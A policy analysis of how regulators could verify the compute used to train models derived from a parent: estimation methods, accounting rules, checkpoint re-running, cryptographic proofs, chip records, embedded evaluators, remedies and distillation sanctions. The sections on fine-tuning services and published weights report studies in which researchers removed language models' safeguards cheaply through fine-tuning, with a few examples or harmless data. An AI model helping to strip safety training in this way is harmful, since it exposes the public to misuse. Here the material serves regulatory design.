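Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 30 days at 40% utilisation. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶, or about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the European threshold for systemic risk.

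The two methods use different records, so an inspector can check one against the other. Suppose a company reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion more tokens. By the first method, that takes 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. On the same chips at 40% utilisation, the training should need about 133,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for five and a half days. If the company's cloud bills show 400,000 chip-hours, the company has to explain the other two-thirds. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed runs, testing or poor utilisation.

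Utilisation is usually the least certain number. If the true figure was 30%, an estimate that assumes 40% is a third too high. Reinforcement learning often has lower utilisation than pretraining, because a model generates its attempts one token at a time. Peak speed can also mislead, since many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. An inspector therefore needs the logs from the training run itself. A company's total stock of chips is a much worse guide, because many are serving customers or running experiments.

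### What a 30% margin does to a growth limit

The European Commission accepts both methods. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, reports that an estimate must be accurate to within 30%. That margin is twice the 15% cutoff Pistillo and Villalobos would use for fine-tuning, and almost as large as the Commission's own one-third criterion.

How much estimation errors matter depends on which figures the inspector compares. Suppose a derived model used 15% more training compute than its parent, and someone estimates the two totals separately. If the parent's estimate is 30% too high and the derived model's is 30% too low, the derived model appears to have used 38% less compute than its parent. With the errors reversed, it appears to have used 114% more. An inspector could not enforce a 15% limit by comparing estimates with errors this large.

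A better method would be to estimate only the further training and divide it by the parent's total. A true addition of 15% would then appear as anywhere from 8% to 28%. If everyone also used one agreed figure for the parent, the range would narrow to between 10.5% and 19.5%. The limit would still not reliably separate 12% from 18%, but it would catch any addition above about 21%.

A developer knows the parameter and token counts of its own runs almost exactly, so a growth rule could require a much smaller margin wherever the first method applies. The full 30% makes more sense for bought services and for runs with poor records.

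Under a fixed threshold, a dishonest developer gains only by underreporting compute. A relative limit also gives it a reason to overreport the parent's compute, because a higher figure leaves room for more further training. The rule should therefore settle the parent's figure when the parent is assessed, before anyone knows how much training they will want to add.

### What should count

The total depends on a choice about which activities to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute the developer uses to make the model, including compute for dataset creation, training a teacher for distillation, and development branches later discarded. The paper doesn't mention the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but a principle this broad would cover them.

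Guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches and repeated computations. Casper and colleagues argue that developers would respond by moving work into the exempt categories.

The choice can determine whether a model complies. Suppose a company modifies a parent the size of Qwen3-8B, which took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The additions in this example are hypothetical.

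| What the count includes | FLOP added | Share of parent's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 2 × 10²³ | 12% |
| Final run and generating synthetic data | 3 × 10²³ | 18% |
| Both, and three abandoned runs | 6 × 10²³ | 35% |

The first count is below the 15% cutoff and the last is above Europe's one-third line.

Abandoned runs matter less than the final run for predicting capability, because they left nothing in the weights. They still matter somewhat, since a developer who trains four versions and keeps the best gets a better model than one who trains a single version. Under a growth limit, developers could list abandoned runs separately, as long as the parent's runs are listed the same way. If the parent's total includes every failed experiment and the derived model's total covers only the final run, the growth ratio will be too low.

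One of the two exemptions Casper and colleagues allow is for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Developers might label ordinary improvements as safety work, so they would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that an auditor can check.

The other exemption covers open models and datasets that a developer obtains free from someone else. The compute used to make them is often impossible to trace, and anyone can use them anyway. This exemption suits an absolute threshold but not a growth limit, which requires knowing the parent's compute even if the parent was free. Casper and colleagues leave open how to treat a developer who starts from an open model that is already over a threshold.

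The European guidelines similarly exempt the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, according to Orrick. A developer might try to exploit this by publishing its own synthetic data just before training on it. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released openly in the previous six months or so.

They also recommend separate thresholds for compute and for money. Expert-written text costs a lot but takes no compute, while machine-generated text costs little but takes a lot of compute. If there were only one threshold, a developer could stay below it by switching to the other kind of text. Spending is also easier to audit than compute when a developer buys a teacher model's answers and can't see how much compute produced them. Under a growth limit, an unusually large bill for expert-written chemistry problems would be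 worth investigating even if the training on them was brief.

### Saved checkpoints and partial re-running

An itemised report still has to be verified. The main technical proposal is to repeat small parts of the training and check whether the results match the record.

Proof-of-learning relies on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes the encrypted record a developer would hand over. It contains each checkpoint, the list of data used to reach it, and anything else needed to continue training, such as the state of the optimiser (the program that adjusts the weights). An inspector loads one checkpoint, trains on the listed data, and rejects the record if the result differs too much from the next checkpoint.

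*SciCheck* (2026) adds a way to do this without keeping every checkpoint. It was designed for scientists' training runs, but a developer could follow the same steps:

1. The developer divides the run into segments of a fixed number of optimiser steps and saves the checkpoints.
2. After each epoch, meaning a full pass through the data, it combines the hashes of that epoch's checkpoints into a single hash and publishes it on a ledger.
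3. Only then does a random draw choose which segments to check. The draw could use the next block of a blockchain, which nobody can predict.
4. The developer keeps the chosen segments and deletes the rest.
5. The inspector confirms that the saved files match the published hash, re-runs the chosen segments and compares the results.

The match is never perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. *SciCheck* therefore compares the gap with the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the developer never computed the segment, or computed it on other data, the gap should be much too large.

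#### How many segments to check

If a share f of the segments is false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is (1 − f)^k. When 10% of the record is false, 29 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. When 1% is false, the same chance requires 299 checks.

Random checks are therefore good at exposing a largely invented record but poor at finding a short, secret addition. If the company that reported 4 trillion tokens of general text had replaced 10 billion of them with chemistry, only 0.25% of the segments would be false, and the inspector would need about 1,200 checks. A developer could make the undeclared training even harder to find by putting it all in one segment.

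*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests running tests that take little compute on every segment as a countermeasure. For example, an inspector could look for a segment in which the weights moved unusually far. A checkpoint should also predict the text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text that comes later in the record, and an inspector can measure this without re-running any training.

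The same work lists constraints that would make a training record harder to fake. The order of the data would have to be verifiably random, the checkpoints would have to improve as scaling laws predict, and a separate account of the developer's chips would limit the compute available for faking one. The scaling-law check is probably weaker for derived models, because gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are less regular than gains from pretraining.

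#### Checking the two ends

A derived model's starting weights are easier to check than a root model's. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* warns that a developer could secretly train a root model on private data first and then present the result as the random starting weights. A derived model should start from its declared parent, and a hash can confirm that in minutes. The last checkpoint must also match the hash of the released model. Otherwise the developer could hand over a truthful record, keep training, and release the result.

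Reinforcement learning requires a fuller record. A model's attempts at a task vary randomly, so an inspector can't expect to reproduce them by running the model again. The developer would have to save the attempts and their grades as well as the checkpoints. The inspector would then have to test separately whether the recorded model was likely to have produced those attempts.

#### Cost and readiness

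*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) identifies three ongoing overheads: pauses in training to save checkpoints, storage for those checkpoints until the inspection, and compute for the checks. All three would probably grow in proportion to the developer's total compute.

The storage needed depends on the model's size. The usual optimiser keeps two running averages for each weight, so a complete checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per parameter if each number takes four bytes. That is roughly 100 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model and 12 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. A thousand checkpoints of the smaller model would fill about 100 terabytes, which a company can afford. *SciCheck*'s deletions would save little storage in pretraining, where developers often go through most of the data only once. A rule for language models would need to require that hashes be published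 and segments drawn more often than once per epoch.

Confidentiality is a harder problem than storage, because the inspector needs the developer's weights, data and code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) proposes running the checks in a data centre that both sides trust, and estimated that partial re-running was then one to five years away. No such data centre appears to exist yet. Ordinary confidentiality rules might be enough between a national regulator and a company in the same country, as they are for tax inspections.

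### Proofs about the data and the finished model

Re-running shows that training on certain data leads from one checkpoint to the next. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) aims more broadly to prove which data went into a model, including how much there was and whether any of it was likely to teach a dangerous skill. The developer gives the inspector a training transcript consisting of the data, the code and the checkpoints. The paper's methods withstood all the attacks on proof-of-learning published by then and worked in experiments on two language models. Like re-running, they require an inspector whom the developer trusts with its secrets.

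Cryptography might remove that requirement. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers that went into it. *VeriLoRA* (2025) applies this to LoRA, a common and efficient kind of fine-tuning that leaves the parent's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The method proves every part of the process, from the model's predictions to the changes in the added weights, while keeping the model and the data private. It worked on open models with billions of parameters. The paper lists lighter proof systems as a next step, to reduce the hardware and time needed.

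This kind of proof would suit a growth limit well, because most derived models come from light fine-tuning. But it shows only that the developer trained on some fixed set of private data. An inspector who never sees the data can't tell whether it was about cooking or nerve agents, unless the developer also proves something about its content.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) judge that proving the full training process of a large language model would take too much computation. In their method, the developer commits to the finished model's weights and then proves what loss it reaches on particular passages of text. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. For the operations benchmarked, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Checking it took under half a second with passages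 of 512 tokens.

Nobody proves a whole training run this way because it would take too long. If each 512-token passage needed its own 41-second proof, proving 10 billion tokens of fine-tuning would take about 25 years on the same equipment, and that would cover only the model's predictions, not the adjustments to its weights.

A proof of loss could stop a company from reporting one model's result as another's. It would not confirm the reported compute or training data, and like any measure of loss, it would largely miss the effects of reinforcement learning.

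### Records from chips and cloud providers

The checks described so far all start from records that the developer made. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider also has a record of how many it supplied and for how long. The provider's bills can reveal that the developer greatly understated its compute, unless the provider helps to conceal it, but they don't show what the chips were doing. A developer that owns its data centres has no independent provider whose records can be compared with its own.

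Chips that keep their own records could fill that gap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that issue signed certificates of the work they have done, which would be hard to forge. It discusses three levels of detail:

- The chip reports how much computation a training run used.
- It also distinguishes AI work from other work, or pretraining from later training and from everyday use.
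- It verifies facts about the model or data, such as whether a dataset contains material useful for building weapons.

These are proposals for what chips could do. The first level would be enough to check a compute ledger and would reveal the least about a developer's methods. The second would probably have trouble with reinforcement learning, because a model making practice attempts does much the same computation as one answering customers.

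*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips also log occasional snapshots of the weights they hold. The developer would have to produce a training transcript that explains each snapshot, so an undeclared run would leave snapshots that match no transcript. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes a related constraint that any model in large-scale use must have a declared training history. This could catch a model trained on unmonitored chips.

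Records of computation work best for large runs. The chemistry fine-tuning in the earlier example took 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which eight modern chips could finish in under two days at 40% utilisation. That job would not stand out in a cloud provider's bills. Hardware records could help enforce a limit on compute, but for small, dangerous modifications a regulator would depend on the developer's data records and on tests of the model.

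### Evaluators inside the company

People with access to a company's staff and systems can already do some of what these technical methods are meant to do. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

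METR is the only organisation in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions in the upper two tiers, but only in narrow categories set in advance, and the evaluators may say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified.

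Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture off limits to its outside evaluators. An evaluator who doesn't know how many parameters a model uses for each token can't apply the usual formula for compute, and would have to work from chip-hours or trust the company's total. Anthropic restricts architectural details because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company says it generally tries to share these details after internal approval when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Checking a growth limit would usually justify sharing them, and a law could remove the company's discretion.

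The independence of evaluators is also a concern. Anthropic requires its evaluators to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they have given it access and free use of their models. But experts quoted by CNA object that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. CNA also cites a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Evaluators who need a company's invitation also have to consider whether they will be invited back, unlike bank examiners, who have access by law.

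### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The federal government has asked for outside review but has not required it. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. An executive order of 29 September told the government to use the term in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

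The accord asks each company for four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

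Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. The similarity is limited, because a company could satisfy the third layer with an auditor who visits occasionally and never sees a training log. The accord appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

A growth limit also requires a different kind of audit, because a company might have excellent controls against hacking by its models and still misstate how much training it added to one of them. The standards meetings would be a natural place to agree on a format for compute and lineage records, so that auditors at different companies check the same things.

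### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which was separate from the embedded arrangement, shows what the public can and can't learn from this kind of inspection. According to a German translation of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic gave METR figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and how training compute was divided among areas, along with test results for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones.

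With those figures, METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, which no outsider could have done from published information. Interviews and surveys were less useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees in informal Slack polls estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and that METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. An inspector of a growth limit should also expect interviews and surveys to be less useful, and should ask for logs first.

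Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, say that they depended on redacted material, and list the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

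According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly because the details are commercially sensitive. The company's other reason was that the details could speed up its rivals. This is a serious concern, because publishing methods for faster progress would work against the purpose of most limits on AI.

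The embedded evaluators have better terms because Anthropic can redact only within the agreed categories. But Anthropic names compute and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and a growth limit depends on knowing both.

A rule could largely avoid this conflict by showing the public less than the inspector. The inspector would need the parameter counts, chip-hours and data records, but the public would need only the growth ratio, the margin of error, and the inspector's statement of which records it had checked and which the company had withheld. A competitor would learn very little about how to build a derived model from knowing that it used 24% more compute than its parent, give or take 5%.

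## Acting on a breach, and the case of public weights

When a test or audit shows that a derived model has exceeded its limit, the remedies depend mainly on who holds the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can withdraw the model within hours, but nobody can withdraw weights that have been published.

### Hosted models

For a hosted model, the simplest remedy is to move customers back to the last version that passed. The developer normally still has that version and can correct and retest the new one before offering it again. If only one skill has risen too far, a regulator could leave the new version in use with restrictions, such as limiting it to vetted customers until a full assessment is complete.

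The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission similar powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, and it can require the provider to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't limit how far a new version may exceed its parent, so the Commission could punish a company for failing to assess a much more capable version, but not simply for making one. A fine alone leaves the model in use, so it suits a late report or a false compute figure better than a dangerous skill.

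In the United States, Anthropic's suspension of Fable and Mythos under export controls in June 2026 showed that models can be withdrawn in practice. The company restored access on 1 July, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. A July House bill would give the government a more general power to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

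Withdrawing a model can't retrieve the answers that customers have already collected to train other models. The developer can also keep using the model internally unless the withdrawal order covers internal use.

### Models adapted through a fine-tuning service

The provider of a fine-tuning service keeps the weights, so it can read the training examples, refuse the job, test the result before the customer can use it, and revoke access later. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers removed GPT-4's safeguards through its fine-tuning service. They point out that a provider can detect and revoke such a modification, but not one made to downloaded weights.

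But a provider may not notice a breach. In another experiment that Toh and Jain cite, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards, so reading the training examples is not enough. Running a short test of dangerous skills on every fine-tuned version would be safer. The provider holds both models, so it can ask them the same questions.

Revocation also fails if the customer can return under another name. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, and OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba in June over suspected distillation. Yet the Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, as export law allowed. To make a revocation last, a provider needs to know who owns its customers.

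### Published weights

A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, update safeguards and discontinue the model. According to Toh and Jain, it loses all these powers over a copy once someone downloads the weights. Three weaker remedies remain.

The first is the licence, which a developer can end if a company breaks its terms. Ending it doesn't delete any files, though, and the developer has to know who has them. Many open licences also permit almost any modification, so a derived model could exceed a growth limit without breaching the licence.

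A site such as Hugging Face can also remove the model. This makes it harder for casual users to find, but anyone with a copy can still use it or upload it again. Blocking the file by its hash won't stop someone who saves the weights in another format.

Action against identifiable companies is the most useful remedy. If a company runs a derived model for paying customers, a regulator can treat the model like any other hosted model, even if the parent's weights are public. How many users such action affects depends on the model's size. At four bits per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most users of such a model will probably rely on a company to run it. At the same precision, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop, so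 action against companies would not affect people who run it themselves.

### Why an assessment does not carry over

An assessment before release covers one set of weights. Toh and Jain describe how other people can then fine-tune those weights, merge them with other models, build them into an agent with tools or remove their safeguards, and upload the results for others to modify again. The original may pass its assessment even though many of its derivatives would fail, and no mechanism ensures that anyone tests the derivatives before use. The models in use differ more from the assessed model with each generation.

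Toh and Jain base this on experiments showing that modifiers can remove safeguards with little money or data. In one, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of compute. In another, about a hundred training examples were enough to remove safeguards.

This evidence is strong for safeguards but weaker for skills, because removing a refusal doesn't teach a model anything new. An assessment of a model's skills may therefore remain more accurate after modification than an assessment of its safeguards. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss barely improved its hacking, but that result depended on the parent and on the training methods of 2025. A modifier with better methods, or with a stronger teacher's outputs, could add skills that the assessors never saw.

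### Leaving room before release

Since nobody can recall published weights, a limit on their derivatives has to apply to the parent before release. The parent must be far enough below the dangerous level that likely modifications would not reach it:

highest acceptable score = dangerous level − gain from worst-case fine-tuning − allowance for better methods

Suppose assessors consider a score of 60% on a chemistry test dangerous. They fine-tune the parent as hard as they can, which adds 12 points, and allow another 8 for future improvements in training. The developer could then publish the weights only if the parent scored 40% or less. A hosted model could safely score higher, because its provider can retest each new version and withdraw it.

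The allowance for better methods is the hardest number to set. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, $1 million of fine-tuning in two years will achieve what $36 million achieves now. Assessors could account for this by giving their worst-case attempt 36 times the budget they expect a real attacker to have, but that would be expensive, and the sixfold figure is very uncertain. No allowance can last forever, but it may only need to last until better open models replace the parent as the obvious starting point.

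Toh and Jain propose a broader scheme in which access depends on risk. Models for learning could have public weights, models for research would have tighter controls as they became more capable, and frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations. An independent body would judge each model on its capability, its autonomy, the fields in which it could do harm, and its intended use and safety record. The strictest of the four results would determine its access tier. The safety record includes whether safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, which is the right test for a parent. Toh and Jain don't specify how much room a parent needs for later growth, so whoever sets a growth limit would have to choose that number.

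A developer could also offer the model through a fine-tuning service for several months before deciding whether to release the weights. This would show how much real customers can improve the model. Customers with harmful aims would probably wait for the weights, so the developer would still need worst-case testing.

### Sanctions over unauthorised distillation

The dispute over Kimi K3 and other Chinese models has led American officials to consider penalties against developers who derive models by extracting another model's abilities without its owner's permission. Distillation itself is not illegal, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

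The main options are financial sanctions and the Commerce Department's Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company anything covered by American export rules, and licence applications for the most recently listed companies face a "presumption of denial", according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. Being listed could severely restrict Moonshot's access to American chips, software and cloud services, according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*.

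As of early December 2026, the government appears not to have used either penalty over distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 23 July that both would be "on the table". Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no listing by mid-October, and in mid-November the Commerce Department was still referring reporters to Bessent's statement. On 23 November the department listed seven companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, over suspected chip smuggling rather than distillation. Alibaba called its subsidiary's listing "erroneous".

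#### The bills in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0 in April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would have the government identify the companies responsible for extraction, publish a list of them and consider penalties. Hansen was still urging its passage in mid-November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) lists three export measures as agreed additions, and all three concern chips and chipmaking equipment.

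The US Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* requires both sanctions and an Entity List designation for every company identified, whereas the House bill lets the President decide whether to impose sanctions. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that discretion is more useful because the government can withhold a penalty in return for better conduct. The Senate bill preserves some of that leverage by letting the President waive the penalties after certifying to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest.

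The definition of extraction is a bigger problem. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports the objection that the House bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. Critics want the bill to require deliberate account fraud as well as systematic extraction, and a public summary of the evidence against each company. The same objection applies to the Senate bill, which counts breaking a ban on using outputs for training as extraction. That bill covers any foreign person, so a French start-up could face sanctions even if it used its own name and paid for every answer.

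Sanctions have practical limits too. Just Security cites research suggesting that extracted abilities spread from a few Chinese laboratories to others through open weights and published techniques, a spread that penalties on named companies can't easily stop. It also warns that sanctions could burden American cloud providers and American companies that have built products on Chinese open models. It suggests transition periods and general licences to reduce the disruption.

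Even a well-drafted sanctions law would be a poor way to enforce a growth limit, because the penalty depends on how a developer obtained the teacher's outputs. A developer with permission to use them could train a student that exceeds any limit without being penalized, while one without permission could be put on the Entity List even if its student were weak.

#### What has slowed developers so far

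Two other measures have had more effect than the threat of sanctions. Providers have made their models harder to distil, and a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of large overseas data centres. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the barriers to distillation to slow updates to existing models sooner, because they affect post-training, and the Commerce Department rule to affect the pretraining of new flagship models. The Business Times reports that if Moonshot lost all access to overseas computing, the time between its major releases could grow from the usual six months to a year or longer.

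Neither measure requires proof that one model descends from another, so both are easier to apply than a penalty for a breach. But they are much less precise, since the computing rule slows a developer's original work as much as its work on distilled models.

China's commerce ministry calls distillation a common and neutral technique and threatens countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

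### The industry letter of July 2026

American companies have objected too. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, first had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. By 2 August it had 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The later version that Microsoft published lists Google, Amazon and OpenAI as signatories, but not Anthropic.

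The letter calls distillation "a widely used technique for model improvement, evaluation, and validation". It asks policymakers to address unlawful extraction with targeted legal and commercial measures instead of sweeping restrictions. American officials reply that they already distinguish legitimate distillation from large-scale theft, and the Senate bill exempts training that the model's owner permits.

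That reply answers the letter's complaint about sanctions but doesn't help justify a growth limit, which would apply whether or not the owner had given permission. A better answer is that a growth limit need not restrict distillation. Developers could use any technique they liked, as long as someone assessed any result that went far beyond the last assessed model.

The letter's case for open weights is harder to answer. Cyber defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and outside researchers can find faults in a public model that its developer missed. A strict limit before release would deprive both groups of the strongest weights. Vetted access to hosted models would partly meet their needs, though Toh and Jain concede that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands.

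But the letter also accepts that developers can't control published weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. This undermines its request for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", because a regulator can wait for evidence of harm before acting on a hosted model, but with published weights that evidence may arrive too late for the regulator to do much.

### The cost to small developers

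The letter argues that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced work without training a model from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. A growth limit could hurt these groups, because they might have to pay for assessments and the models available to them would be weaker.

Worst-case testing of the parent largely avoids the first drawback, because most small developers could then work within the tested range. The second drawback is real, because if the limit kept published models 10 index points lower than they would otherwise be, small developers would be working with models about eight or nine months further behind the frontier. A rule could reduce this drawback by basing the margin on dangerous skills alone, so that a model that excels at law or translation could still qualify for release.

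Small developers might also switch to foreign models whose makers face no such limit. The letter warns that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas, and a national rule can't prevent a foreign company from publishing its weights. The rule could still apply to companies that offer derived models to domestic customers, wherever the parent came from. That would protect those customers but leave foreign developers with an advantage elsewhere.

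### Whether small models catch up anyway

Some researchers expect cheap models to approach the best ones whatever anyone does, which would make a limit on strong parents a temporary measure at best. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, base this on the diminishing returns to compute. They start from a scaling law:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective training compute and 1.7 is the floor. Two developers each start with $1,000 of compute, or about 10²⁰ FLOP. One never increases its budget, but cheaper chips and better algorithms still multiply its effective compute by about 3.9 a year. The other gets the same gains and also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows about fourteenfold a year.

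The richer developer pulls ahead at first. By this formula, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when both developers' losses are approaching the floor, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of the 2.8-fold that Gundlach and colleagues assume, the difference after ten years is only 0.03.

A small difference in loss can still come with a large difference in ability, as with GPT-4o and o3. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach skills that go beyond predicting human text. In their evidence, models that are cheap to run have come much closer to the best ones on a standard test, but the gap among models of similar size seems constant or growing, and they call the data on that gap inconclusive.

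Distillation is also one reason cheap models are catching up, so a limit that covered distilled students would slow the convergence that people who raise this objection consider inevitable.

The argument is strongest against a rule that covers only large training runs, because dangerous skills would eventually appear in models far below any compute threshold. It is weaker against a limit based on test results, which would apply to a low-compute model as soon as it acquired those skills. Delay also has some value. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor's view that you "can't stop software at the border" and should harden your defences instead. Hardening takes time, so a limit that delayed a dangerous skill by two years would give defenders two more years to prepare.
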